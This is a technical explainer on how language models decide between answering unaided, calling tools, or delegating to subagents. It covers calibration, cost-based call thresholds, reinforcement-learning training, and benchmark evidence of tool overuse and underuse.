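# How language models decide when to use a tool or delegate, and what they need to know about their own reliability

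## Answering directly, calling a tool, or handing the task on

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Developers now routinely connect these models to tools (outside programs such as calculators, search engines and code interpreters) and to other models that can take over part of a job. For each task, a connected model can answer from what it learned in training, call a tool, or delegate. The best choice depends largely on how likely the model is to be right without help.

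Suppose a model has a calculator and a search engine. If a user asks for 12 + 7 or the capital of France, calling a tool would only add delay and expense, because practically every current model gets both right each time. If the user asks for 1,234,567 × 7,654,321, the answer is 9,449,772,114,007, and a model that writes out all thirteen digits in one go can easily get one wrong, while a calculator will not. If the user asks for the date the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was established, the answer is 6 May 2013, which appears in few documents. The model may have learned it in training, or it may produce another date that looks just as plausible.

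Another model would divide the four questions differently. One that reliably does long multiplication in writing has little need for the calculator, and one whose training data included the Hall of Fame's Wikipedia article has little need for the search engine. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) compared two models of the same size and design that were trained on different text. On a test set of trivia questions, the first model correctly answered 650 that the second got wrong, and the second correctly answered 826 that the first got wrong. For each of those 1,476 questions, looking up the answer would have helped one model and been unnecessary for the other.

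A model's unaided success rate on a question, *p*, is how often it answers correctly without tools. Researchers estimate this by asking the model the same question many times. Its assisted success rate, *q*, is how often it answers that question correctly with the tool. A model's knowledge boundary separates the questions it answers reliably without tools from those it does not, and training moves this boundary.

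### How a tool call works

The model requests a calculation, and the application around it, such as a chat program, runs the calculator. The application first sends the model the user's question and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a specification of its inputs. The model then writes either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a structured request that names the calculator and gives the expression to evaluate. The application runs the calculator, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. The thirteen digits are now in the model's context, the text it processes as it writes, and it continues with a final answer or another call.

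OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes the same sequence in five steps. By default, the model determines whether to call a tool and how many times, but a developer can require or forbid a call.

A model therefore decides whether to call a tool by generating the next piece of text. It assigns probabilities to the opening of a tool request and the opening of a direct answer, possibly after writing out some reasoning, and then writes one of them. If the model has an estimate of its own reliability, that estimate affects the decision only by shifting those probabilities.

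Every tool call adds at least one round trip between the model and the application, and the tool descriptions take up billed space in the context even when the model calls no tool. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who use the company's Claude models, therefore advises against tools for summarisation, translation and general-knowledge questions. This is a sensible starting point, but a model's reliability varies within general knowledge, since it is more likely to know the capital of France than the founding date of a rodeo museum.

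Even a faultless tool doesn't guarantee a right answer. One early tool-using model, for example, generated a request to divide 85 by 23 for a sentence about 85 patients who made up 23% of a group. The calculator correctly returned 3.70, but that number was not useful. So *q* also depends on the model, which has to ask for the right thing and use the result properly.

### How a subagent differs from a tool

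A subagent is a separate model instance that receives a subtask and returns a report. The orchestrator is the model that splits up the task and chooses what to delegate and to whom. For the orchestrator, delegating is much like calling a calculator. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents a software kit in which the model starts a subagent through a tool named "Agent", whose main input is a written brief.

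A calculator applies a fixed procedure to its input, while a subagent reads the brief, reasons about it, makes its own tool calls (dozens, if it is searching through files) and writes up what it found. Its context normally starts with its own instructions and the brief, but none of the orchestrator's conversation or earlier results. Only its final message goes back to the orchestrator. The kit also has a variant, called a fork, that starts with a copy of the conversation so far.

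This arrangement keeps intermediate material out of the orchestrator's context, and several subagents can work at once, so a set of independent subtasks takes only as long as the slowest one. It also adds new ways to fail, since the brief may leave out a detail the subagent needed. The subagent may also run on a weaker or stronger model, which makes the orchestrator's record on similar tasks a poor predictor of how the subagent will do. And the orchestrator gets a summary instead of the evidence. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* acknowledges that the overhead is sometimes not worth it. A single search is enough to find one founding date, but collecting the founding dates of every rodeo hall of fame in the United States, with sources, is a more natural task to delegate.

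### Overuse and underuse

Tool overuse means calling a tool when the model would have done as well or better without it. Tool underuse means answering directly when a tool would have raised the chance of success enough to justify the call.

The words "or better" are there because a tool call can make an answer worse. A search for the Idaho museum might return a page about a different one, and a model that had the right date may then copy the wrong one. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) runs a model on each training question with and without tools. It separates questions that the model can answer only with tools, questions where tools are redundant, and questions that the model gets right alone but wrong with tools.

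In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define the overuse rate as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly without tools but still calls a tool on when it has the option. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly without tools, and calls a tool on 20 of those 80, has an overuse rate of 20%. The definition is easy to apply, but it treats every question as either known or unknown, so a question with *p* = 0.6 is classified by the result of a single attempt. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) also counts calls that add no information, such as a call to a tool unrelated to the problem. Under this definition, a model can overuse tools even on questions it cannot answer.

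Underuse has had less attention than overuse. Most tool-use benchmarks reward successful calls and do little to test whether a model refrains when it should, according to *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), while recent work on the knowledge boundary has concentrated on cutting unnecessary calls. The paper treats overuse and underuse as miscalibration in opposite directions.

### Calibration and discrimination

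Miscalibration is a slightly loose word for it, because a confidence estimate can be bad in two separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual success: of the answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail, whatever the absolute level. Take ten questions, and two models that each get five of them right:

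| | Confidence on the five right answers | Confidence on the five wrong answers | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model Y | 90% | 80% | 85% | 50% |

Model X is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Model Y is badly overconfident, yet its confidence perfectly separates its successes from its failures. If each model searches whenever its confidence falls below 85%, Model Y looks up exactly the five answers it would have got wrong. Model X will look up everything or nothing, whatever the cut-off. But if the developer had fixed the cut-off at 70% in advance, Model Y would never search and would get all five answers wrong. Discrimination limits how good the choices can become, and calibration determines whether a cut-off chosen beforehand, for instance from the price of a search, falls in the right place.

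Poor calibration is often the easier fault to fix, because a record of past results shows how far to shift the numbers. Kadavath and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on human preferences looked very badly calibrated, but that a single adjustment to the spread of their probabilities largely corrected this on three tests. This kind of rescaling can't help Model X, because its numbers are all equal.

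The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, so Model X scores 0.5 and Model Y scores 1. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both calibration and discrimination, and lower is better. Model X scores 0.25 and Model Y scores 0.325, so choosing by Brier score alone would select Model X, even though its confidence is useless for deciding when to search.

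Real models show the same split. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in a large trivia set, then trained models to predict, from the question alone, the share that would be correct. They called this estimate P(IK), for the probability that "I know". On new trivia questions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. On arithmetic, which was not in this training, its AUROC was higher, at 0.928, but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. The model could still rank sums by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its confidence levels were inaccurate. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training cut the Brier score to 0.042.

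They also used the two models with different training data to test whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is in general. The first model's average P(IK) was 46% on questions that only it could answer and 41% on questions that only the other could. That gap reflects a little self-knowledge, but general difficulty would account for most of what P(IK) captures. P(IK) also responded to new information. When the 52-billion-parameter model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%, and this rose to 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article was placed before the question.

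### From early experiments to reinforcement learning

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, studied where a tool call helps. They had a model insert candidate tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, kept only those whose results made the following words easier for the model to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. On one set of factual questions, the trained model called a tool 40% of the time. It scored 44.3% on the questions it answered without a tool, against 34.9% for the whole set with tools switched off, which implies that it would have got only about 21% of the others right unaided. With the tool, it got 53.0% of them right. Schick and colleagues call this being calibrated "to some extent", though in the terms used above it is discrimination. On a second set, the same model called a tool for only 8.5% of questions and scored 19.3%. It scored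 26.3% when a change of settings made it call a tool almost every time, so it had been underusing the tool if calls take little computation. Schick and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores how much computation a call takes. Their study, which used a model with 6.7 billion parameters, and the one by Kadavath and colleagues both predate today's models by several generations, so the figures are out of date, though the methods have lasted. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places Toolformer in a period when developers taught tool use by example. It describes a shift from 2024 towards reinforcement learning, in which models also learn when to call a tool and when to rely on their own knowledge.

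### Rollouts, rewards and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the more successful attempts more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, including its tool calls and their results. Each rollout earns a reward, a number that in the simplest case is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model. Using current rollouts matters here because the knowledge boundary moves during training, and rollouts from earlier versions reflect where it used to be.

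A reward means little without something to compare it with. Getting 12 + 7 right is no achievement, while getting the thirteen-digit product right may be one. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which has the model attempt the same question many times (64 in that work) and scores each attempt against the others. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage of rollout *i* is

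$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. A limit on the size of each step keeps the model from lurching after one lucky group.

Suppose the model attempts the large product eight times. Four rollouts call the calculator and are all right. The other four answer directly, and only one is right. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The average advantage is +0.77 for calling the calculator and −0.77 for answering directly, so the update makes the model more likely to use the calculator on questions like this one.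 The lucky direct answer still gets the same +0.77 as the rollouts that used the tool. Every token the model wrote in a rollout also gets that rollout's advantage, whether it belongs to a well-judged call or a pointless remark.

*DeepSeekMath* applied the method to written mathematical reasoning. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses the same advantage formula for mathematics with tools and rewards each attempt according to a rule-based check. On 12 + 7, all eight rollouts would be right whether or not they called the calculator. Every reward would then equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero, and the model would not learn from that question to avoid unnecessary calls.

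## When a call is worth its cost

A calculator call doesn't change a model's answer to 12 + 7, but a reward for correctness alone gives the model no reason to skip the call. Comparing a call with a direct answer requires counting the call's cost. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and each call costs *c*, measured as a fraction of the value of a correct answer. If a user values a correct answer at 50 cents and a search costs 2.5 cents, including fees and waiting time, then *c* is 0.05.

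A model that answers directly has an expected reward of *p*, its unaided success rate on that question. A model that calls the tool is right with probability *q* but pays *c* whatever happens, so its expected reward is *q* − *c*. It should call if and only if

$$q - p > c$$

Both *p* and *q* depend on the model and the question. When *c* is zero, as it is under an outcome-only reward, any improvement justifies a call.

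Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved the same rule for cascades, in which one classifier handles each input first and may pass it to a second that uses more compute. It is optimal to pass an input on exactly when the second classifier's chance of being right exceeds the first's by more than *c*.

### A worked example

Take a search tool with *q* = 0.90 and *c* = 0.05. Calling it has an expected reward of 0.85 on every question, so the threshold is *p* = 0.85. If the model's true success rate is 0.95, a call loses 0.10. If it is 0.30, a direct answer loses 0.55. The model has to act on its own estimate of *p*, though, and that estimate may be wrong:

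| True *p* | Model's estimate of *p* | Choice | Expected reward | Best possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | Call | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | Answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | Answer | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | Call | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.84 | 0.86 | Answer | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

The model only needs to know whether the true rate *p* is above or below the threshold, which is 0.85 here. If it estimates 0.80 when the true rate is 0.30, it loses nothing, because both numbers are below the threshold. An estimate of 0.86 for a true rate of 0.84 leads to the wrong choice even though it is off by only 0.02. The loss from a wrong choice is the distance between *p* and the threshold, in this case 0.01. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the same result for cascades.

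A model that reported 99% confidence whenever *p* was above 0.85 and 1% whenever it was below would therefore make the right choice every time, as long as *c* stayed the same. If *c* rises to 0.30, the threshold drops to 0.60, and those two confidence levels no longer separate the questions that need a search from those that don't.

When a tool is good and the penalty for calling it is small, a missed search can lose much more than a needless one. In this example, a needless search loses at most 0.15, on a question the model always gets right without searching, while a missed search can lose up to 0.85. Needless searches can still lose more in total if easy questions are common enough. Six needless searches at *p* = 0.95 lose a total of 0.60, slightly more than one missed search at *p* = 0.30.

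*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions about obscure facts. When the model used retrieval, its reward for a correct answer was multiplied by a discount γ, drawn at random between 0.10 and 0.65. Retrieval therefore raises the expected reward only when γ*q* is greater than *p*, where *p* and *q* are the model's chances of answering correctly without and with retrieval. Retrieving every time raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8% but lowered the average reward from 0.226 to 0.213, because the discount outweighed the gain in accuracy. When the model decided for itself, it retrieved for 61% of questions and its average reward was 0.283. Adding corrected estimates of its success rates to the prompt raised the average reward only to 0.293, even though the correction had cut the average gap between the model's stated confidence and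 its accuracy from 62 percentage points to 3.

### The tool's reliability matters too

The threshold in the example stays at 0.85 only because *q* is 0.90 for every question. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of giving the correct founding date of a museum that few web pages mention, and searching would raise this to 32%. The gain of 0.02 is less than the cost of 0.05, so the model shouldn't search. On a long multiplication, the same model might have *p* = 0.80 and, with a calculator, *q* = 0.99. The gain of 0.19 is well above the cost, so it should use the calculator, even though it is much more confident about the product than about the date. If it decided by confidence alone, it could search for the date and multiply without the calculator, and both choices would be wrong.

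Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough to decide when to call a helper if the helper's error rate is the same on every input. Confidence can fail as a guide when the helper is a specialist, good at some inputs and poor at others. Search engines are specialists in this sense, since they do well on facts that many pages report. Confidence can also fail when the correct answers are partly random, because the model then sends the helper questions that nobody could answer reliably.

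When a model is almost always right on its own, the tool's reliability stops mattering. No tool can raise a success rate above 1, so the gain from a call is at most 1 − *p*. With *c* = 0.05, a model that is right at least 95% of the time gains nothing overall by calling a tool. Tools may even make it less accurate. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* reports that access to tools lowered the accuracy of most models it tested on easy arithmetic problems.

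In much of the research, the model's uncertainty triggers the call, which amounts to estimating *p* and assuming *q*. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that most decide whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in its output.

### Facts that have changed

A model's success rate on a question can fall without any change to the model, because facts go out of date. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines the staleness of a fact as the probability that it is out of date when someone asks, given that it was true when the training data ended. If a model would have named a football club's coach correctly 95% of the time when its training data ended, and there is a 40% chance that the club has since changed coach, its success rate is now about 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. With the threshold at 0.85, an 11%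 chance of a change is enough to make a search worthwhile.

A model's confidence does not always fall with its success rate. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models about heads of government, sports coaches, company chairs and owners. One of them, a Llama 2 model with training data up to September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. Existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error performed close to chance at identifying facts that had changed, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.57. *LLMLagBench* (2025) describes a medical case in which a model gave guidance based on outdated, less protective thresholds without expressing doubt.

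Sampling the model repeatedly doesn't help either unless someone checks the samples against current answers, because thirty identical replies may all name last year's coach. The model can instead reason about how often that kind of fact changes. Coaches, for example, change far more often than capital cities. To do this, the model needs today's date and the date its training data ended. It helps if developers supply both, because *LLMLagBench* finds that models can misstate their own cut-off.

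### When to stop calling

Most agents can call a tool again after seeing the result. The decision to do so should start from the model's current chance of being right, given everything now in the context, instead of its unaided success rate. Suppose its estimated chance is 0.30 at the start, 0.70 after one search, 0.82 after two and 0.85 after three. The successive gains are 0.40, 0.12 and 0.03, so if each search costs 0.05, the model should stop after two. Money already spent should not affect the decision, because it is gone whether the model stops or continues.

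A model that considers only the next call can stop too early. Suppose it has to say which of two museums opened first and knows neither date, so it has a 50% chance of guessing right. Finding one date may leave that chance at 50%, while finding both might raise it to 95%. The next search appears worthless, but the two searches together add 0.45 to the chance of a right answer, against a total penalty of 0.10 for making them. The model should therefore compare stopping now with the best plan that continues, however many calls that plan takes.

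Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, apply this comparison to the related problem of choosing how many tools from a ranked list to give an agent before it runs any of them. They show that this choice takes more than a perfect estimate of whether the agent already has enough tools, because it also depends on how much the next tool would help. If an agent has a 50% chance of having everything it needs, it should get another tool if that tool has a 40% chance of completing the set, but probably not if the chance is 2%. Their method learns from past tasks and weights each mistake by how much worse it makes the result, so mistakes count for little when adding a tool and stopping are about equally good. On a retail customer service benchmark, the method cut the number of information-gathering tools given to the agent from 7 to 4.4, with a similar success rate.

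Language models can do this kind of calculation if they have the numbers. Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on a version of Pandora's box, a search problem that the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the player can either guess a box or look inside one first, but each look shrinks the eventual reward. When the prompt left out each box's probability of holding the prize, the model's choices matched the reference strategy in 23% of 100 games. When the prompt included the probabilities, they matched in 94%, and the average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625, against 0.649 for the reference strategy. With its written reasoning switched off, the model matched in only 20% of games even with the probabilities. The 23% is weak evidence about the model's reasoning, because a player who doesn't know the odds is unlikely to play well. The 94% suggests that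 for a model that reasons before acting, the hard part is getting good estimates.

### Need, gain and budget

Those estimates are hard to check because a single rollout shows the outcome either with the call or without it. *ToolGate* (2026) makes this point about agents that work with images, and treats each call as a problem in the value of information, a concept from 1960s decision theory. Researchers can observe both outcomes by running the model on each question with and without the call.

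That is what Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did with six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They ran every question without the tool, with a compulsory call and with the choice left to the model. Three of their six tasks used web search and three used a calculator. The analysis separates three properties of a call:

- **Necessity**: whether the model's answer without the tool falls short of an acceptable standard.
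- **Utility**: the score with the tool minus the score without it, which is a one-run measurement of *q* − *p*.
- **Affordability**: whether the gain justifies the cost, or, with a budget of *K* calls, whether the question is among the *K* with the largest gains.

If a budget allows *K* calls, using them where the gains are largest means calling wherever the gain exceeds some cut-off, and that cut-off serves as *c*.

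One of the search tasks asked for a paragraph about each of 500 people, products and other subjects taken from real chat logs. The score is the share of an answer's factual claims that a checking model judged correct, and the percentages are how often the model searched:

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
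| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched and Llama always did, so neither decided question by question whether to search. Searching every time added almost nothing to GPT-5.5's average score, because the searches that helped and the searches that hurt nearly cancelled out. Picking the better of its two answers to each question, with and without search, would have added nine points.

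The hindsight column overstates what a model could achieve, however, because it picks the better of two answers after seeing how both turned out, and so includes luck. If a model had an 80% chance of being right with or without the call, and the two attempts were independent, picking the better answer afterwards would give 96% accuracy, but no decision made in advance could beat 80%. Wu and colleagues call their optimum an upper bound for this reason. The problem is probably worst for GPT-5.5, which ran with more random sampling than the open models.

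Searches tended to help where the model needed help. GPT-OSS-120B's unaided answers scored below the top band on 350 questions, and a search moved 44% of these up a band. Of the 150 already in the top band, 32% dropped after a search, though some would have dropped on any second attempt because they could not move up. One that dropped was about "Sky Blue". Without searching, the model described the colour, and every claim checked out. The search returned pages about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and the resulting paragraph about football scored 0.58.

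The calculator gives exact results and is free to run, so *c* is close to zero and needless calls do little harm as long as the model uses the results properly. GPT-5.5 got 99% of the shorter multiplications right without the calculator. With it, the model called it on 66% of them and got every answer right. Llama 3.2 3B failed to use the calculator properly so often that its score fell from 17% without it to zero with it, which put *q* below *p* even though the calculator itself made no mistakes.

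To measure the models' own estimates, Wu and colleagues also asked each one whether it needed help, and treated a tool call as a sign that it expected the tool to be useful. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well but often called tools at the wrong times. GPT-5.5 both overestimated and underestimated its need, and sometimes searched after reporting that it needed no help. These measurements are rough, because the stated need changed with the wording of the question, and a model may call a tool out of habit without expecting it to help. The gain from a call was also harder to predict than the need for one, presumably because the gain depends on what the tool will return.

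The models made worse choices when they had a budget. They had $10,000 for all 500 questions, and the price per search varied. Most overspent even when the prompt stated how many searches they had left, and all of them failed to control their spending when they had to calculate this themselves. They also did poorly at picking the questions where a search would help most. Part of that shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that sees questions one at a time can't know whether a later question would benefit more from its last search, while the ideal allocation is based on the results for all 500.

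### Only when necessary?

A stricter principle doesn't depend on what a call costs. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that an agent should use external tools only when this is "epistemically necessary", meaning that it can't complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has. In their example, two agents are asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers. One looks up each man, the other answers from memory, and both are right. Wang and colleagues count the lookups as a mistake, though expense isn't their main reason. They argue that tools only move the difficulty of a task elsewhere, and that an agent which keeps delegating what it could do alone will not get better at it.

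Their agent estimates its chance of succeeding without tools and calls one only if that estimate is below a threshold α. If the tool's reliability *q* is the same for every question and α equals *q* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of a call, this is the same as the cost rule. If *q* or *c* changes and α does not, the two rules can lead to different decisions.

Low-cost verification is the hardest case for the principle. Suppose a model is 90% sure of a date and a quick lookup costs 0.01. If the lookup leaves correct answers alone and fixes a share *r* of the wrong ones, then *q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*r* exceeds the cost *c*. With *r* = 0.8, the gain is 0.08, eight times the cost. An agent with α = 0.85 would skip the check because it can already answer fairly reliably, and would lose 0.07 on average. Checking is more worthwhile when mistakes are more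 serious. For a drug dose, where a correct answer may be worth thousands of times the cost of a lookup, a model that is 99% sure should still check.

Verifying an answer is not always worthwhile. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a lookup corrects 80% of its wrong answers but also leads it to abandon 10% of its right ones. Its accuracy becomes 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.89, slightly down from 0.90, even before counting the cost of the call.

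Wang and colleagues could reply that "reliably" means something stricter for a drug dose than for opera, and they do let α vary with risk tolerance and the demands of the deployment. But if α rises with the stakes and falls as calls become more expensive, their principle becomes the cost rule. A web page for the version they presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, *Agents Should Invoke External Tools ONLY When Epistemically Necessary*, moves in that direction by adding the relative cost of internal reasoning and external calls. Under this version, delegating immediately can be rational when reasoning is much more expensive than a call, and the remaining objection is to delegating by default.

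*Before Agents Decide* (2026) addresses the opposite default, in which an agent answers before it has the evidence. Its example is a puzzle cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time, so the agent can't work out the stickers on the other faces by reasoning about the visible one. Wang and colleagues would agree that this agent needs to turn the cube. The disagreement is about the date that the model is 90% sure of, where whether to make a call depends on *q* and *c*.

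Wang and colleagues also argue that needless calls hold back a model's abilities, but they don't test this with an experiment. The cost rule ignores this possible effect because it considers one question at a time. The argument is weak for a deployed model whose parameters are fixed, since answering the Verdi question from memory won't make the model better at opera questions later. It is more plausible during reinforcement learning, because a model that always calls the calculator produces no direct answers for training to reinforce.

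## How often models call when they need not, and fail to call when they should

To find a model's wrong decisions, researchers run it on the same questions first without tools, to estimate *p*, and then with a free choice, to see when it calls. Calling when *p* is high suggests overuse, and answering directly when *p* is low suggests underuse. Confirming either also requires an estimate of *q*. Wu and colleagues got one by forcing the model to call, but most studies don't do this.

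If a model answers a question correctly half the time without a tool, an estimate of that rate from eight attempts is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and one from 1,024 attempts by less than 2. Researchers also have to choose how often a model must be right to count as reliable. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) have the model try each question ten times and treat a tool as necessary if it fails even once. This standard is strict, because a model that is right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* counts a question as easy if the model gets at least half of eight attempts right. A question the model gets right 70% of the time would almost certainly be classed as needing a tool by the first standard and very probably as easy by the second.

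In many benchmarks, human annotators or a strong language model decide in advance whether each task needs a tool, without testing what each model can do unaided. Every tested model therefore gets the same label. This works for questions like today's weather in Paris, which no model can know from training, but for 1,234,567 × 7,654,321 either label will be wrong for some models, because some can work out the product unaided and others can't.

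*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) altered the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to suppress tool calls that a benchmark's fixed labels mark as needless. At one strength of the intervention, the measured misuse rate fell from 80% to 43%, but accuracy also fell, from 81% to 73%. The model did significantly worse without the tool on the questions where the intervention prevented a call, so some of the calls labeled needless had been helping.

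### Easy and hard school maths

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* tested 16 models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, first unaided and then with a Python interpreter that they could use or ignore. Each model tried every problem eight times in each condition. Its easy problems were those it got right in at least half of its unaided attempts, and the rest were hard, so the two groups differ from model to model. These are nine of the results:

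| Model | Easy: accuracy without → with Python | Calls per easy problem | Hard: accuracy without → with Python | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 0.10 | 11.2% → 17.0% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% → 86.5% | 0.86 | 11.9% → 62.9% | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 0.44 | 23.4% → 68.5% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 0.98 | 9.0% → 20.1% | 1.26 |
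| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 0.09 | 26.1% → 54.5% | 0.10 |
| SimpleTIR-7B (RL-trained) | 89.9% → 96.9% | 1.20 | 19.3% → 52.7% | 1.83 |
| ReTool-32B (RL-trained) | 98.1% → 91.8% | 3.09 | 13.0% → 12.2% | 2.90 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 99.2% → 97.6% | 0.56 | 8.1% → 10.3% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (open) | 88.6% → 39.4% | 0.70 | 23.2% → 8.9% | 0.58 |

Every model made some tool calls on easy problems, averaging 0.93 per problem, and most called only slightly more often on hard ones. Call rates varied much more between models than between easy and hard problems. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both got 99.3% of their easy problems right unaided, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 called Python about ten times as often. The four models trained with reinforcement learning to use tools made the most calls on average, which the paper attributes to rewards that depend only on the final answer. Their rates also varied widely, from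 0.21 to 3.09 calls per easy problem.

Fourteen of the 16 models did worse on their easy problems when Python was available. The paper attributes this to needless calls, which lengthen the context without adding information. But part of the drop comes from how the problems were sorted. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it succeeds on at least four of eight attempts, the problem counts as easy, and the model's average score in such cases is 61%. On eight new attempts it would average 50%, an apparent loss of 11 points unrelated to tools. If it succeeds on three or fewer, the problem counts as hard, the average score is 31%, and new attempts would show an apparent gain of 19 points. This regression to the mean makes tools look worse than they are on easy problems and better than they are on hard ones.

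Combining the two groups removes the distortion, because the lucky and unlucky scores offset each other. When each group is weighted by its size, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls from 95.3% without Python to 91.5% with it, and DeepSeek-V3.2's falls from 96.3% to 91.8%. Gemini 3 Pro loses 11.5 points on easy problems but only 2.2 overall, because it did much better with Python on the hard ones. The paper gives group sizes for 15 of the models, and 13 of those do worse overall with the tool. Regression to the mean therefore can't explain the whole effect, at least on this benchmark.

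The gains on hard problems are less trustworthy. A call can correct only the attempt in which it is made. GLM-4.6 made 0.10 calls per hard problem, so its calls could have added at most 10 points, but it gained 28. Chance must account for some of the rest, and the different prompt in the tool condition may account for more. The Claude Haiku 4.5 result is also odd. Only 360 of the 1,319 problems were easy for it, and its overall unaided accuracy works out at 36%, less than half that of the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B. A fault in the set-up, such as in how answers were extracted, is a more likely explanation than an inability to do school maths.

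The paper repeated the test on 60 problems from AIME, a difficult competition for American school students. On the 50 problems that were easy for GPT-5.2, the model's accuracy fell from 99.75% to 52.25% with Python. A loss that large, at 1.33 calls per problem, suggests a problem with the set-up as well as with the model's choice of when to call. Some of the other groups are too small to use. ReTool-7B, for example, had only one easy problem.

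Calls to irrelevant tools are easier to score, because no model should call a tool when none of those listed could help. In tests of this kind from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard tool-use benchmark, the leading models correctly made no call 80.2% of the time on average, and the open models 62.5%.

### Calls barely fall as unaided success rises

For a finer measure, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* had models attempt each GSM8K and AIME problem 1,024 times without tools, then eight times with Python available. It grouped the problems into 11 bands by success rate without tools. With 1,024 attempts per problem, luck hardly affects which band a problem is assigned to, so regression to the mean is negligible.

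The number of calls stayed roughly level across the bands of *p*, although a model that made good use of its own *p* would call less as *p* rose. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems with *p* above 0.9, more than on those it rarely solved. Where *p* was below 0.2, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no call. Python helped Qwen3-8B most where *p* was between 0.2 and 0.4, and Gemini 3 Pro most where it was between about 0.1 and 0.3. It lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy where *p* was above about 0.8, and that of Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, where *p* was above about 0.7.

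Accuracy falls at high *p* here too, and the result is more convincing because this experiment doesn't have the sorting problem. The call counts are less stable. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem at high *p* in this experiment but 0.56 per easy problem in the previous one, although nearly all the problems in both groups come from GSM8K. Something other than the problems must have changed how often it called.

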